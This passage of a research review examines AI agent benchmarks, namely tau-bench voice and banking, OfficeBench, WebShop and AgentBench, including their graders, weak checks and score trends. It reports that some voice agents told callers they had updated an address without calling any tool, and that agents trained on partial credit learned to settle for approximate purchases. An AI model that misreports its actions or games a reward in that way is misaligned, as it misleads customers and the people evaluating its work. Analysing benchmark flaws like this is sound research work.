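Authentication, where the agent establishes who is calling, was the main bottleneck. The agent must find the customer's account before it can read an order or change anything. In a typed chat, it can copy an email address from the customer's message into the tool call. On the phone, it has to work out the spelling from sound, and one wrong letter makes the lookup fail. Context usually helps a listener guess a misheard word, but it helps little with an unfamiliar surname. Ray and colleagues told the agents to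 ask callers to spell names and addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the lookup failed. The agents still got them wrong, and some stopped responding after several attempts.

An agent that fails at this point scores zero, and the episode doesn't show how it would have handled the refund or the flight change. A low voice score is therefore weak evidence that an agent misunderstands the rules. But better transcription would not fix every failure. Two raters looked for the first serious error in 91 failed calls, all from tasks that text agents or voice agents with clean audio could complete. They attributed 26 of the errors to the agent's transcription and 29 to its logic. In 12 more calls, the agent made something up, such as telling a caller it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't called any tool.

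### Where the scores stand in late 2026

The text versions of retail, airline and telecom no longer separate the leading models. Sierra's *τ-voice*, another update from spring 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each average about 85% on them. Researchers at Stanford University mark the benchmark as saturated in AIMS's *tau2-bench* entry, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. That maximum may be lower than 100%, because *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that some tasks in the revised benchmark are still impossible to solve.

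| Subset | Recent high score | Version and date | Simulated user | Separates leading models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, airline and telecom, text | about 85% on average, three models | τ-bench family, spring 2026 | Not given (GPT-4.1 in the 2025 telecom study) | No |
| Banking | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max | τ³-bench, December 2026 | Not given (GPT-5.2 at release) | Yes, except at the very top |
| Voice | 67%, xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | τ³-bench, April 2026 | Not given (GPT-4.1 at release) | Yes, as of April |

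The voice record was 30% in August 2025, so it more than doubled in eight months. Sierra attributes 29 points of the rise to the newest xAI agent. That figure fits a starting point of 38%, the earlier xAI agent's score with realistic audio. The new agent reasons during the call, which supports the idea that a lack of reasoning explained much of the gap between voice and text.

GPT-5.5 led the banking test with 37.4% in Sierra's results from May. In August, Pinecone (2026), a company that sells search software for AI agents, quoted a score of 46.4% for GPT-5.5 from the official leaderboard. The score for GPT-5.2 had also risen, from 25.5% at release to 32.2%. Higher scores for the same named models suggest that the tasks, the scaffold or the search tools changed, though neither company explains the difference. The rise from 25.5% in March to 51.3% in December therefore reflects some progress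 but also, it seems, a change in the measurement.

The December figure comes from *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a run of the test by the independent company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 follows with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. All three are within one point, or about one task out of 97, so their order means little. The differences are larger lower down. Models from the major American developers ranged from 26% to 46% on the August leaderboard.

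High scores on the older airline and retail tasks may partly reflect memorisation, because the tau-bench policies have been public since 2024. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, changed every value in those two policies before reusing them, so that models couldn't rely on recalling the originals. They kept the telecom and banking values because they had seen far less memorisation there. If models have indeed memorised less of the telecom policy, GPT-5's score of 90% in telecom, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1, is better evidence of improved ability than a similar rise in retail or airline would be.

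Sierra's new benchmark instead requires the AI system to build a customer service agent from a company's scattered records and conversations with a simulated client. The score is based on how well the finished agent serves simulated customers. Claude Opus 5 built agents that passed 23.9% of these tests, while reference agents built by human experts passed 82.2%. *Hyper-τ-bench*, Sierra's announcement of the test, traces many of the failures to how the AI systems built the agents. For example, they asked the client at most four questions, even when only the client knew 20 or more of the requirements.

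## Office work across several applications

OfficeBench tests whether an agent can take information from one office application, use it in another, and choose the right operation in each. Unlike the customer service tests, where the agent works with one company's records and follows that company's rules, OfficeBench has no customers or rulebook. One example from Wang and colleagues is an instruction to email everyone in today's meeting. The agent has to get the names from the calendar and send the messages through the email program.

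Of the 300 tasks, 93 need one application, 95 need two and 112 need three.

### Text operations in place of screens

In OfficeBench, the agent uses each application through a short list of text operations and never sees a screen. The nine applications have 23 operations in total. Word's four operations create a document, read it, write text to it and convert it to PDF. Excel's reading operation returns each cell's position and content as text, and its writing operation fills one cell at a time. The agent also has PDF, calendar and email applications, a program that recognises text in images (OCR), a shell for typed system commands, and ChatGPT, which it can ask for help. The ninth application, System, has one operation that submits the task and another, switch_app, that opens a different application.

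Python libraries carry out these operations inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that can be identical for every run. Emails and calendars are stored there as ordinary files, so the grader can inspect all the results of the agent's work. The contents are synthetic. For example, a list of exam results contains student names from ChatGPT and randomly generated scores.

Passing therefore doesn't show that an agent can find a menu or close a dialog box with a mouse. Wang and colleagues chose this design partly because new tasks take little work to add. They report that annotating OSWorld, a 2024 test that uses real desktop software, took about 1,800 hours of human work.

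The number of applications is also an imprecise label, because it describes the route the annotators had in mind, and the grader doesn't check which route the agent takes. An agent could in principle use the shell to read and write many of the files directly, without opening the other applications.

### One task with a calendar and email

Suppose the agent works for Bob and has to email the participants of today's meeting. With some invented details, a successful episode could go like this:

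1. The agent switches to the calendar. Its prompt now offers only the calendar's three operations, plus switching and submitting.
2. It lists Bob's events and finds a budget meeting today with Alice and Tom.
3. It switches to email.
4. It sends Alice a message about the meeting.
5. It sends Tom the same message.
6. It submits the task.

The agent would fail if it picked tomorrow's meeting or forgot Tom. If it got stuck and listed Bob's events five times in a row, the program would stop the episode long before the 50-step limit.

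### What the checks let through

The grader runs one or more checks on the saved files, and the agent passes only if all of them succeed. Wang and colleagues use three kinds of checks. Exact checks look for one particular result, fuzzy checks look for key words or values, and code-based checks test whether the result meets a condition that several answers could satisfy.

| Check | Task | What the grader looks for | A wrong result that could pass |
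|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Change Carol's midterm score to 98 | "98" in one particular cell | The agent also changed other students' scores |
| Fuzzy | Add a meeting to Bob's calendar from 10:30 to 11:00 | The start time, the end time and the word "meeting" | The agent deleted Bob's other appointments |
| Code-based | Find a time for Bob and Tom to have dinner | A shared dinner event and no overlapping events | Dinner is at four in the morning |

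The paper shortens some of its examples, so the real checks may be stricter than those shown. But some of the checks shown look even weaker. In one task, the agent has to summarise a notice in a PDF file, and the check shown only tests whether a file with the right name exists, so a blank document would pass.

OfficeBench could miss many harmful side effects of an agent's work. Some of its exact checks compare a whole file with a reference copy, but many look only at the requested output. Tau-bench's retail and airline graders would catch an unrequested change, such as a deleted appointment. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) counts side effects separately on another set of workplace tasks. In March 2024 the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of those tasks but caused unintended harm on 26%, for example by sending an email to someone who shouldn't have received it. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed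 89% and caused such harm on 2.5%.

### Results in 2024

| | One application | Two | Three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 60.0% | 21.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 50.6% | 11.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.8% | 41.1% | 5.4% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.9% | 32.6% | 7.1% | 26.0% |
| Two students | 96.0% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.3% |

Agents typically failed because they repeated an operation that had already worked, tried to use operations that did not exist, or planned badly. As an example of bad planning, some agents tried to edit PDFs directly. The PDF application has no editing operation, so the agent has to convert the file to Word, edit it there and convert it back.

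Wang and colleagues also tested switch_app by removing it and listing every application's operations at each step. GPT-4o's score fell from 47.0% to 44.3%, a difference of eight tasks, and each step used about 50% more text. They concluded that switching helps agents manage several applications. Llama 3's results fit this conclusion less well. Including switch_app raised its score on tasks that needed one application from 29.0% to 39.8%, but lowered its score on tasks that needed more than one from 24.2% to 21.7%. Since Llama 3 improved only on the tasks with the least need to switch, the benefit may have come from the shorter list of operations.

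### Are more applications harder?

Almost all of the drop in scores comes when a task needs a third application. GPT-4o did only slightly worse with two applications than with one, and Llama 3 did slightly better. In *LEGOMem*, Han, Couturier and colleagues (2025) ran a team of GPT-4o agents on about half of the tasks. The team passed 49.3% of the tasks with one application, 58.5% with two and 33.3% with three.

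The annotators made the three-application tasks by extending two-application ones, so the tasks differ in more than the number of applications. In one of the originals, the agent reads a list of participants in Excel and puts a training session in each person's calendar. In the extended version, it must also email the details to everyone, which adds work and another result that has to be right.

A constant error rate per application would not produce this pattern either. If GPT-4o had an independent 64.5% chance of handling each application correctly, it would pass 42% of two-application tasks and 27% of three-application tasks. It actually passed 60% and 21%.

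*OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. It reuses the 300 OfficeBench tasks but moves the details into long conversations between the user and an assistant, which the agent has to search. It also adds 302 new tasks of the same kind, generated by language models.

| | OfficeBench tasks: one, two, three applications | New tasks: one, two, three applications |
|---|---|---|
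| o3 | 73%, 71%, 30% | 68%, 61%, 59% |
| GPT-5 | 75%, 66%, 26% | 62%, 56%, 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56%, 43%, 13% | 75%, 63%, 47% |

On the new tasks, adding a third application lowered o3's score by less than two points, compared with a 40-point drop on the old ones. This may be partly because the researchers removed new tasks that o3 could not solve, although human reviewers put some back. The number of steps doesn't explain the large drop on the old tasks. The average rose from 6.3 steps with one application to 11.6 with two, though scores barely fell, and then only to 12.7 with three, when scores fell sharply. However, these averages appear to describe successful episodes and may leave out the longest three-application tasks.

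Agents seem to fail these tasks largely because they lack knowledge of this particular environment. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) removed 14 tasks as infeasible and tested Llama 3.1 70B on part of the rest. With only the documentation for the tools it needed, the model passed 29% of tasks with one application, 17% with two and 5% with three. When the researchers added explanations and examples of tool use suited to each kind of task, the scores rose to 90%, 93% and 85%.

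The researchers wrote this advice after watching the agent's mistakes on other OfficeBench tasks. Some of it consisted of step-by-step strategies, so it may have given the agent part of the planning that the benchmark is meant to test. Even so, a low score on the three-application tasks is weak evidence that a model can't carry information between applications, because the model may not know how OfficeBench's versions of those applications work.

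### The human score

The 93.3% for humans comes from two graduate students in computer science. Wang and colleagues don't say how many tasks the students did. They probably did only a sample, because no whole number of passes out of 93 tasks makes exactly 96%. The three figures would fit 25 tasks from each subset, with 24, 24 and 22 passes. The students would then have passed only two fewer tasks with three applications than with one or two.

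Most of their errors were misreadings or slips. One student made a poster but overlooked an instruction to also send an email, and another miscounted the terms in which a student had won a scholarship. Their score shows that a careful person can do most of the tasks and that the grader usually accepts the result, but not how well experienced office workers would do.

The human score in *OdysseyBench* similarly comes from two people, who passed 91.4% of a random sample of the new tasks. The percentages for tasks using one, two and three applications are consistent with a sample of only 35 tasks.

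### Results since 2025

Later studies have used different selections of OfficeBench tasks. *ACON* (2025), which tests ways of shortening an agent's history, leaves out ambiguous tasks and those that require OCR, because a poor text recogniser could make a good agent fail. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) excludes OCR tasks and unsolvable ones, and uses 72 of the 207 tasks that involve two or three applications. *SEPM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses all 300 tasks.

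| Agent | Tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original study | All 300 | 47.0% |
| Team of GPT-4o agents | 152 | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o with written advice | Test portion of the 286 feasible tasks | 89.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95, without OCR or ambiguous tasks | 76.8% |
| Team of GPT-5-mini agents | All 300 | 41.7% |
| The same team with a memory of procedures | All 300 | 54.7% |

GPT-4o's score ranges from 46% to 90% depending on the tasks and the scaffold, so saying that a model "scored 77% on OfficeBench" means little without those details. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same tasks and model. The added memory stores procedures and warnings from earlier tasks, and the 13-point gain again suggests that knowledge of the environment matters. GPT-5-mini is far behind the best models of late 2026, so 54.7% is not an estimate of what current agents can do.

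### What newer office benchmarks add

Several newer tests cover parts of office work that OfficeBench leaves out, including operating the software itself. *OS-Omni* (2026) has agents use the visual interfaces of desktop and mobile applications and grades the resulting state. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes 108 tasks on real operating systems, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents can fail such tests by misreading the screen as well as by planning badly.

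Other office benchmarks set longer tasks or check the finished work more closely. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) uses tasks that take people about two hours on average. The models it tests are much cheaper and faster than human workers, but their documents are not yet as good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a national certification exam and grades them against 7,118 automatic criteria, many of them about fine details of the documents. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) grades its office tasks with both fixed rules and a language model. In one task, the agent calculates a hospital's monthly bed occupancy and writes a workbook with two sheets, so checking only that the file exists would reveal almost nothing about the quality of the work.

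Real requests also arrive in pieces and change. *OdysseyBench* scattered the details of the OfficeBench tasks through conversations, and GPT-4o passed 33.7% of these versions, compared with 47.0% in the original study. Faulty rewriting may explain some of that drop, since an automatic review found all the necessary details in only 81% of the rewritten tasks.

*LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having users revise their requests and come back later. The agent creates a small personal application that works with services such as email and to-do lists, then keeps it running as the user's wishes change. Grok 4.6 passed 76.6% of the individual checks but completed only 19.6% of the workflows. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.6-sol passed more checks than Kimi K3 (71% to 61%) but completed fewer workflows (11.4% to 14.4%).

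## Web shopping and partial credit

WebShop tests whether an agent can find a product that fits a loosely worded request. The agent has to write a search query, check products against the request, and choose options such as size and colour before buying. Unlike tau-bench and OfficeBench, WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets only some of the requirements.

### The shop and its customers

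The site has four types of page: a search page, a results page that lists products, an item page that shows one product with its price and options, and an item-detail page with further text, such as the full description. The agent's only actions are typing a query on the search page and clicking buttons on the other pages, for example to open a product, select a size, go back or buy.

Yao and colleagues filled the shop with 1,181,436 products from Amazon in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Its search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query and returns the top 50. It is simpler than Amazon's own, which the researchers also tried their agents on, but it always returns the same results for the same query. If the agent searches for the full text of a request, the product it describes is among the first ten results about a third of the time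 and missing from all 50 more than half of the time.

The agent may therefore have to reword its search. One request is for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human expert searched in roughly those words, opened one product, then went back and tried "66 x 66 blackout shades", because sellers often abbreviate dimensions. The second search led to a product with the right size and colour.

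Each product also has about three attributes that the agent can't see, such as "long lasting" or "easy to use". The researchers used a program to pick out two-word phrases that were typical of the titles and descriptions in each category, and kept 670 that were specific and made sense to a reader. They then showed crowd workers one product at a time, with its attributes and options, and paid them 15 cents for each request that would lead a shopping assistant to it. The price limit in a request is always above the price of that product.

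A request describes a product that another person has already picked out. The agent doesn't have to judge which of two suitable products is the better buy, or find the cheaper one, because either would get full marks. Pictures don't count towards a match, so under the guidelines for human shoppers, socks that look blue in the photograph match only if the text also mentions the colour.

### The reward formula

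When the agent buys something, a program compares the purchase with the request:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options in the request, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the purchase. The numerator counts the matches and adds one if the price is within the limit. The denominator is the highest count possible. The type factor, r_type, is 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, depending on how well the purchase's title and category match those of the original product. Without this factor, an agent could get a high reward for buying butter instead of plant-based meat, since both can be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two.

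The request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit of 90 dollars, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

| What the agent buys | Matches | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for $80 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same sneakers in red | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
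| The same sneakers in red for $95 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A clearly different kind of product that meets all four requirements | 4 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nothing before the step limit | | | 0 |

Every requirement has the same weight. A customer might accept shoes in the wrong colour but couldn't wear them in the wrong size, yet either mistake lowers the agent's score by the same amount.

### Task score and success rate

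WebShop results are reported as a success rate and a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100. The two can differ because agents can earn partial credit, but only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success. An agent that buys the perfect product three times out of four and otherwise buys nothing has a task score of 75 and a success rate of 75%. An agent that always misses one of four requirements also has a task score of 75, but its success rate is 0%.

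The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the 2022 results on the 500 test requests. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average score on the requests that were not a full success.

| | Task score | Success rate | Average score when not fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 40 |
| Model trained on human examples | 59.9 | 29.1% | 43 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 47 |
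| Average human workers | 75.5 | 50.0% | 51 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 56 |

The rule searches for the exact text of the request and buys the first result without choosing any options. It is a trivial agent, a program with no relevant ability that researchers run to see what it scores. It gets more than half of the experts' task score but only a sixth of their success rate. Most of its partial credit comes from the search engine, which tends to return products of roughly the right kind. A task score of 45 is therefore no evidence that an agent can compare products or choose options.

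Reinforcement learning, which trained the model to increase its reward, raised the task score by 2.5 points but not the success rate. The model visited an average of 4.8 pages per episode, down from 9.4. It got better at matching attributes, product type and price, but worse at choosing options. For the blackout shades, it searched once, opened one product and bought it without selecting a size, which earned a reward of 0.2. It had apparently learned to settle for an approximate match. *VH-GPO* (2026), a later training method, removes this incentive by rewarding the agent only for a perfect purchase, although it still reports both task score and success rate.

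Partial credit also favours buying something over buying nothing. *LASER* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a GPT-4 agent that stores the products it has viewed and rejected, and buys one of them if it is about to run out of steps. This fallback raised the task score from 71.2 to 75.6 but the success rate only from 48.4% to 50.0%. Most of the gain thus came from buying products that did not fully match and that the agent had already rejected, when a real customer would often prefer to buy nothing.

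A graded score is more useful when full successes are rare. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to correct failing agents, ran a small trial in which only 7% of attempts earned the full reward. It then used the average reward as its main measure, because a success rate so close to zero would have shown little difference between methods. AgentBench also scores its WebShop tasks by reward, so those scores are not comparable with success rates.

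### Why experts fail two requests in five

The experts were the seven best of 13 crowd workers Yao and colleagues had selected and trained for the task. These experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, possibly because many requests are impossible, people make mistakes, or the grader rejects good purchases.

Impossible requests can explain at most about 12 of the experts' 40 points of failure. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that can read the hidden attributes and the reward. After a single search, it tries every product in the results with every combination of options and buys the best. It succeeded on 85.4% of requests when it searched for the request text and on 87.8% when it used the expert's last query, so at least 87.8% of requests have a perfect answer that the search engine can find. Many requests must also have several right answers, because searching for the request text usually misses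 the original product, yet the program still succeeded on 85.4% of requests that way.

Human error matters more. Even the best worker succeeded on only 69.5% of requests, and the worst succeeded on 10%. The weaker workers were often impatient and bought the first plausible product after one search, even if it didn't come in the option they needed.

The automatic reward is also too strict about wording. Yao and colleagues rescored 100 expert purchases by hand, accepting synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight", and the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9. For 100 purchases by average workers, it rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. The experts led by almost 14 points when scored by hand, but by less than seven under the automatic reward. Strict matching lowered the experts' scores more, so the task score probably understates differences between good and mediocre agents.

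This check could not reveal purchases that got too much credit, because the rescoring rules only allowed points to be added. According to *ShopSimulator* (2026), which builds on WebShop's code, the grader looks for an attribute in the product's title and description if it isn't in the attribute list. Such a search could give too much credit, for example by counting a shoe as waterproof because its description contains "not waterproof".

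Ma and colleagues looked at 30 requests on which their GPT-4 agent had failed. In 12 cases the search engine had returned nothing suitable, in nine the agent had overlooked a detail, and in the other nine the researchers judged that the purchase met the request. One of these nine purchases, a green table lamp for a living room, was within the budget but scored 0.666. That was lower than the 0.8 scored by a real mistake, a pair of women's shoes in the right colour and size but without the high heels the customer wanted.

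If the same share of the agent's failures on the test requests were actually good purchases, its true success rate would be about 65%, not 50%. Thirty cases are too few for a precise correction, but the problem is large enough to affect comparisons. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* proposes a reward that recognises synonyms. This reward gives the expert purchases a score of 87.7, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between the original reward and the human judgement.

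The requests also limit what a pass can show. Yao and colleagues point out that some attributes are too generic to narrow the search much, while some options are very specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". An agent can use an unusual option like this as a clue to the product and ignore the rest of the request.

### Recent results on different versions of the shop

Many later studies change the shop, the requests or the scoring. *HarnessX* (2026) is a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold after analysing its episodes. Its WebShop test uses 100 requests, and an agent passes if either of two attempts earns the full reward. In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model in a shop with only 1,000 products.

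| Agent | Products | Test | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 1.18 million | 500 human requests, one attempt | 75.6 | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | Not given | 100 requests, two attempts | Not given | 60%, or 76% with a rewritten scaffold |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | Not given | 100 requests, two attempts | Not given | 55%, or 73% with a rewritten scaffold |
| Trained 1.5B model, 2026 | 1,000 | Pool of 500 generated requests | 90.2 | 79.7% |

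The small model's success rate is 20 points above that of the human experts, but its task was easier. Fifty search results cover 5% of a shop with 1,000 products, but only 0.004% of the full shop. A program generated the model's requests, so their wording was probably closer to the product attributes than that of requests written by people. The model had also been trained on other requests in the same shop using the automatic reward, so it may have learned which products the grader accepts as well as how to shop.

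Chen and colleagues also list earlier papers' results for two general models without such training. GPT-4o has a task score of 31.8 and a success rate of 23.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a task score of 42.5 and a success rate of 35.9%. Both task scores are below the 45.6 that the simple rule got in the original shop, although both models succeeded far more often than the rule. In failed episodes, they averaged only about 10 points, compared with 52 for the trained model. They probably ended many episodes without buying anything or by buying a completely wrong product. GPT-4, an older model, did much better in the full shop with a scaffold designed for WebShop, so these low scores may be due more to the scaffold than to an inability to shop.

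The rewritten scaffolds in *HarnessX* raised success by 16 to 18 points for the two larger models. However, the system used the same 100 requests to improve the scaffolds and to measure the improvement, and the reported figure comes from its best round. The gain would probably be smaller on new requests.

Other settings vary too. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 products and allows 30 actions, twice the limit used by Chen and colleagues, while *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) uses 200 test requests and allows ten turns. The original code can also give different results from run to run. Its pages respond to each action in a fixed way, but it draws some prices and price limits at random when it starts, so a product can be within the budget on one run and over it on the next. *ExpeL* (2023), a study of agents that learn from experience,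 replaced the random values with averages to prevent this.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 60% of the shopping requests with an ordinary scaffold and two attempts at each, ten points more than GPT-4 did in 2023 with one attempt. Models improved a great deal in those three years, so the small gain may be due to the grader rejecting good purchases, but the different scaffolds and samples of requests could also explain it.

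## Operating system commands, database queries and household tasks

AgentBench includes WebShop's tasks alongside shell commands, database queries, household chores, games and web browsing. Liu and colleagues created five of its eight subsets and adapted the household, shopping and browsing subsets from earlier benchmarks.

| Subset | Example task | Score | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Count the users whose directories are outside /home | Success rate | 144 |
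| Database | Find how many medals the United States won | Success rate | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | Find which instruments Minnesota-born Nobel laureates play | Accuracy of the list of answers (F1) | 150 |
| Card game | Beat a simple program at a battle between fish | Wins and damage | 20 |
| Puzzles | Work out the story behind a strange event | Share of the story guessed | 50 |
| Household | Put a clean soap bar on the countertop | Success rate | 50 |
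| Web shopping | Buy a redwood-coloured item for less than 70 dollars | WebShop's reward | 200 |
| Web browsing | Find a popular new post on a forum and upvote it | Share of single steps correct | 177 |

### Shell commands in Ubuntu

Each operating system task starts a fresh copy of Ubuntu Linux in a container. The agent controls it by typing commands in bash, a standard command line. At each turn, the agent can run commands, submit an answer or declare the job finished. It fails if it has not finished after eight turns.

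In one example, included in the agents' prompt, the task is to count the files in the directory /etc. The agent lists the directory, but the environment cuts off the list because it is too long. Counting the visible names would give the wrong answer, so the agent runs a second command, `ls /etc | wc -l`, which counts the entries, and submits the result, 220. Other tasks require a change instead of an answer, such as making all the files in a directory read-only except the user's own.

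The grader runs a series of small scripts that check the agent's answer or the state of the system. Each script also receives the output of the scripts before it. The agent passes only if every script ends without an error.

People wrote about half of the tasks. Eight annotators chose difficult questions from a set of 6,000 on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and spent about two hours turning each into a task. GPT-4 wrote most of the others, and Liu and colleagues kept those whose reference solutions passed the checks. GPT-4 had the best score on this subset, 42.4%. Using a model to write tasks may favour that model, as it may have done in tau-bench, but GPT-4 also came first on five other subsets.

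### SQL on a live database

In the database subset, the agent writes SQL commands to work with a MySQL database. In some tasks, it answers a question about a table, and in others it inserts or updates a row. Most of the questions come from public collections. GPT-3.5 generated the insert and update tasks and added new rows to the tables, partly so that models could not rely on having seen the originals in training.

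In one task, the agent has to change the capacity of a team called the Princeton Tigers to 45,000. It must write "Action: Operation", followed by a single-line SQL command in a code block. MySQL runs the command and returns the result. When the agent has finished, it writes "Action: Answer" and a final answer.

For inserts and updates, the grader computes a hash of the table, a short code that depends on everything in it, and compares it with the hash of a correctly changed table, so an agent that also changed another team's capacity would fail. For questions, the answer must match the key exactly, except that the order of items doesn't matter and "5" and "5.0" count as the same number.

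GPT-4 failed the Princeton Tigers task. It correctly identified the table, the column, the new value and the row to change, and wrote that it would carry out the operation. But it gave only a generic template of an update command, without the real names or the "Action" label. A person would have asked it to continue, but the database subset allows no second try after a reply in the wrong format, so the episode ended.

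### Chores in a home made of text

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a simulated home that AgentBench presents only through written descriptions. The tasks cover six kinds of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent reads a description of the room and, at every turn, chooses from a list of allowed actions, such as going to a cabinet, opening it or taking something out. The prompt includes one complete example of the same kind of chore.

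In the soap bar task, the agent is in a bathroom with four cabinets, two sinks, a toilet and a countertop. It has to find a bar of soap, pick it up, clean it and put it on the countertop, in that order. GPT-4 completed the task. It first checked whether it was already carrying any soap, then opened the four cabinets, where it found a bottle of soap but no bar, looked at both sinks and moved on to the toilet. The simulator checks after every action whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent fails if it runs out of actions or produces the same output three times in a row.

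GPT-4 completed 78% of these chores, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it was practically usable in this setting. That conclusion would be too strong for real homes, because the tasks involve no seeing or moving. The agent reads that there is a cloth in the cabinet and picks it up by choosing a line of text. A robot would have to recognise the cloth, find its way to the sink and hold a slippery bar of soap. A good score is evidence that a model knows where people keep things, can search systematically and can put the steps of a chore in order.

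Even that evidence depends on the scaffold. In the 2023 runs, when a conversation grew beyond roughly 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words), the scaffold kept the first message but removed the oldest of the others. Household tasks were the longest in AgentBench, at an estimated 35 turns each, so an agent could lose the record of which cabinets it had already opened and search them again.

### The other five subsets

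In the knowledge graph subset, the agent answers questions by using seven query tools to follow links in Freebase, a database of over 45 million people, places and things. The agent's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the correct answers and few wrong ones.

In the card game, each player commands four fish with different powers. Winning counts for 70% of the score and damage for 30%. In the puzzles, the agent reconstructs a story by asking yes-or-no questions. GPT-3.5 answers them and judges which key points of the story the agent has guessed.

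The shopping subset uses WebShop's graded reward. The browsing subset comes from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human actions on real websites. The agent sees a saved page and the earlier correct actions, then chooses the next action. GPT-4's 29% on browsing is therefore the share of single steps it got right. Even the best models completed less than 10% of whole browsing tasks.

### What a failure meant in 2023

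Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in 2023 and recorded how each episode ended. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in each way, averaged over all models. In the few remaining episodes, the conversation was too long for the model to read.

| | Ended normally | Wrong format | Invalid action | Ran out of turns or repeated itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
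| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

An episode could end normally and still be a failure. In the operating system subset, 75% of episodes ended normally but the average success rate was only 10.8%, so in nearly two-thirds of episodes the agent submitted a wrong answer or wrongly declared the job finished. These failures are good evidence of weak Linux skills. In the household tasks, the share of episodes that ended normally (13.1%) was almost the same as the success rate (13.0%), presumably because an episode ended normally only when the agent had completed the chore.

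Most failures in the knowledge graph and the puzzles came from running out of turns. A knowledge graph question needs at least five tool calls and the agent gets 15, so an agent that fails may have followed the wrong links or wasted too many calls. In a puzzle, a player who can't find the solution simply runs out of questions. An agent can lose a card game through bad strategy or by giving five replies in a row that the game can't accept. In shopping and browsing, a low score can include partial success, since a nearly right purchase earns some credit and one wrong step doesn't make the next one wrong.

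The database task is the clearest case of a test measuring something other than its subject. More than half of the episodes ended because the agent's reply was in the wrong format, whether or not the agent knew the right SQL. About a third of the episodes that ended normally were successful. If the badly formatted ones had succeeded just as often, the average score would have been about 31% instead of 13%. That estimate is probably too high, because weaker models broke the format more often. Across all subsets, wrong formats and invalid actions ended 24% of episodes for the 19 openly available models, but only 11% for the eight commercial ones. A weak model's database score in 2023 may therefore have depended more on following the format than on knowing SQL. Format was a smaller problem for strong models, though perhaps large enough to affect rankings. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on this subset, 36.7%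 to 32.0%.

The 64.1% of household episodes that ended in an invalid action is harder to interpret. An action was invalid if it was not on the list of allowed actions, so the figure mixes wording errors, such as writing "grab the soap" instead of "take soapbar 1", with the errors the test is meant to catch, such as misunderstanding the state of the room and trying to take soap from an empty cabinet. AgentBench replaced badly formatted household replies with the most similar allowed action, and the paper does not explain how so many episodes could still end in an invalid action.

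Liu and colleagues attribute the database errors to the strict check, the lack of a second try and habits from training. The required format differs in details from similar formats that models have seen before, and models may use the familiar version instead. The researchers regard most format and action errors as failures in instruction following, one of the abilities AgentBench is meant to test. They consider running out of turns the main problem overall and take it as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. It ended 33% of episodes on average over the eight subsets, compared with 24% for wrong formats and invalid actions together.

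Their reading is reasonable if the question is whether a model can work inside a particular program, since a company's software also has to read the model's output. But a low database score does not show that a model cannot write SQL. As a test of SQL, the subset lacked what Zhu and colleagues call task validity.

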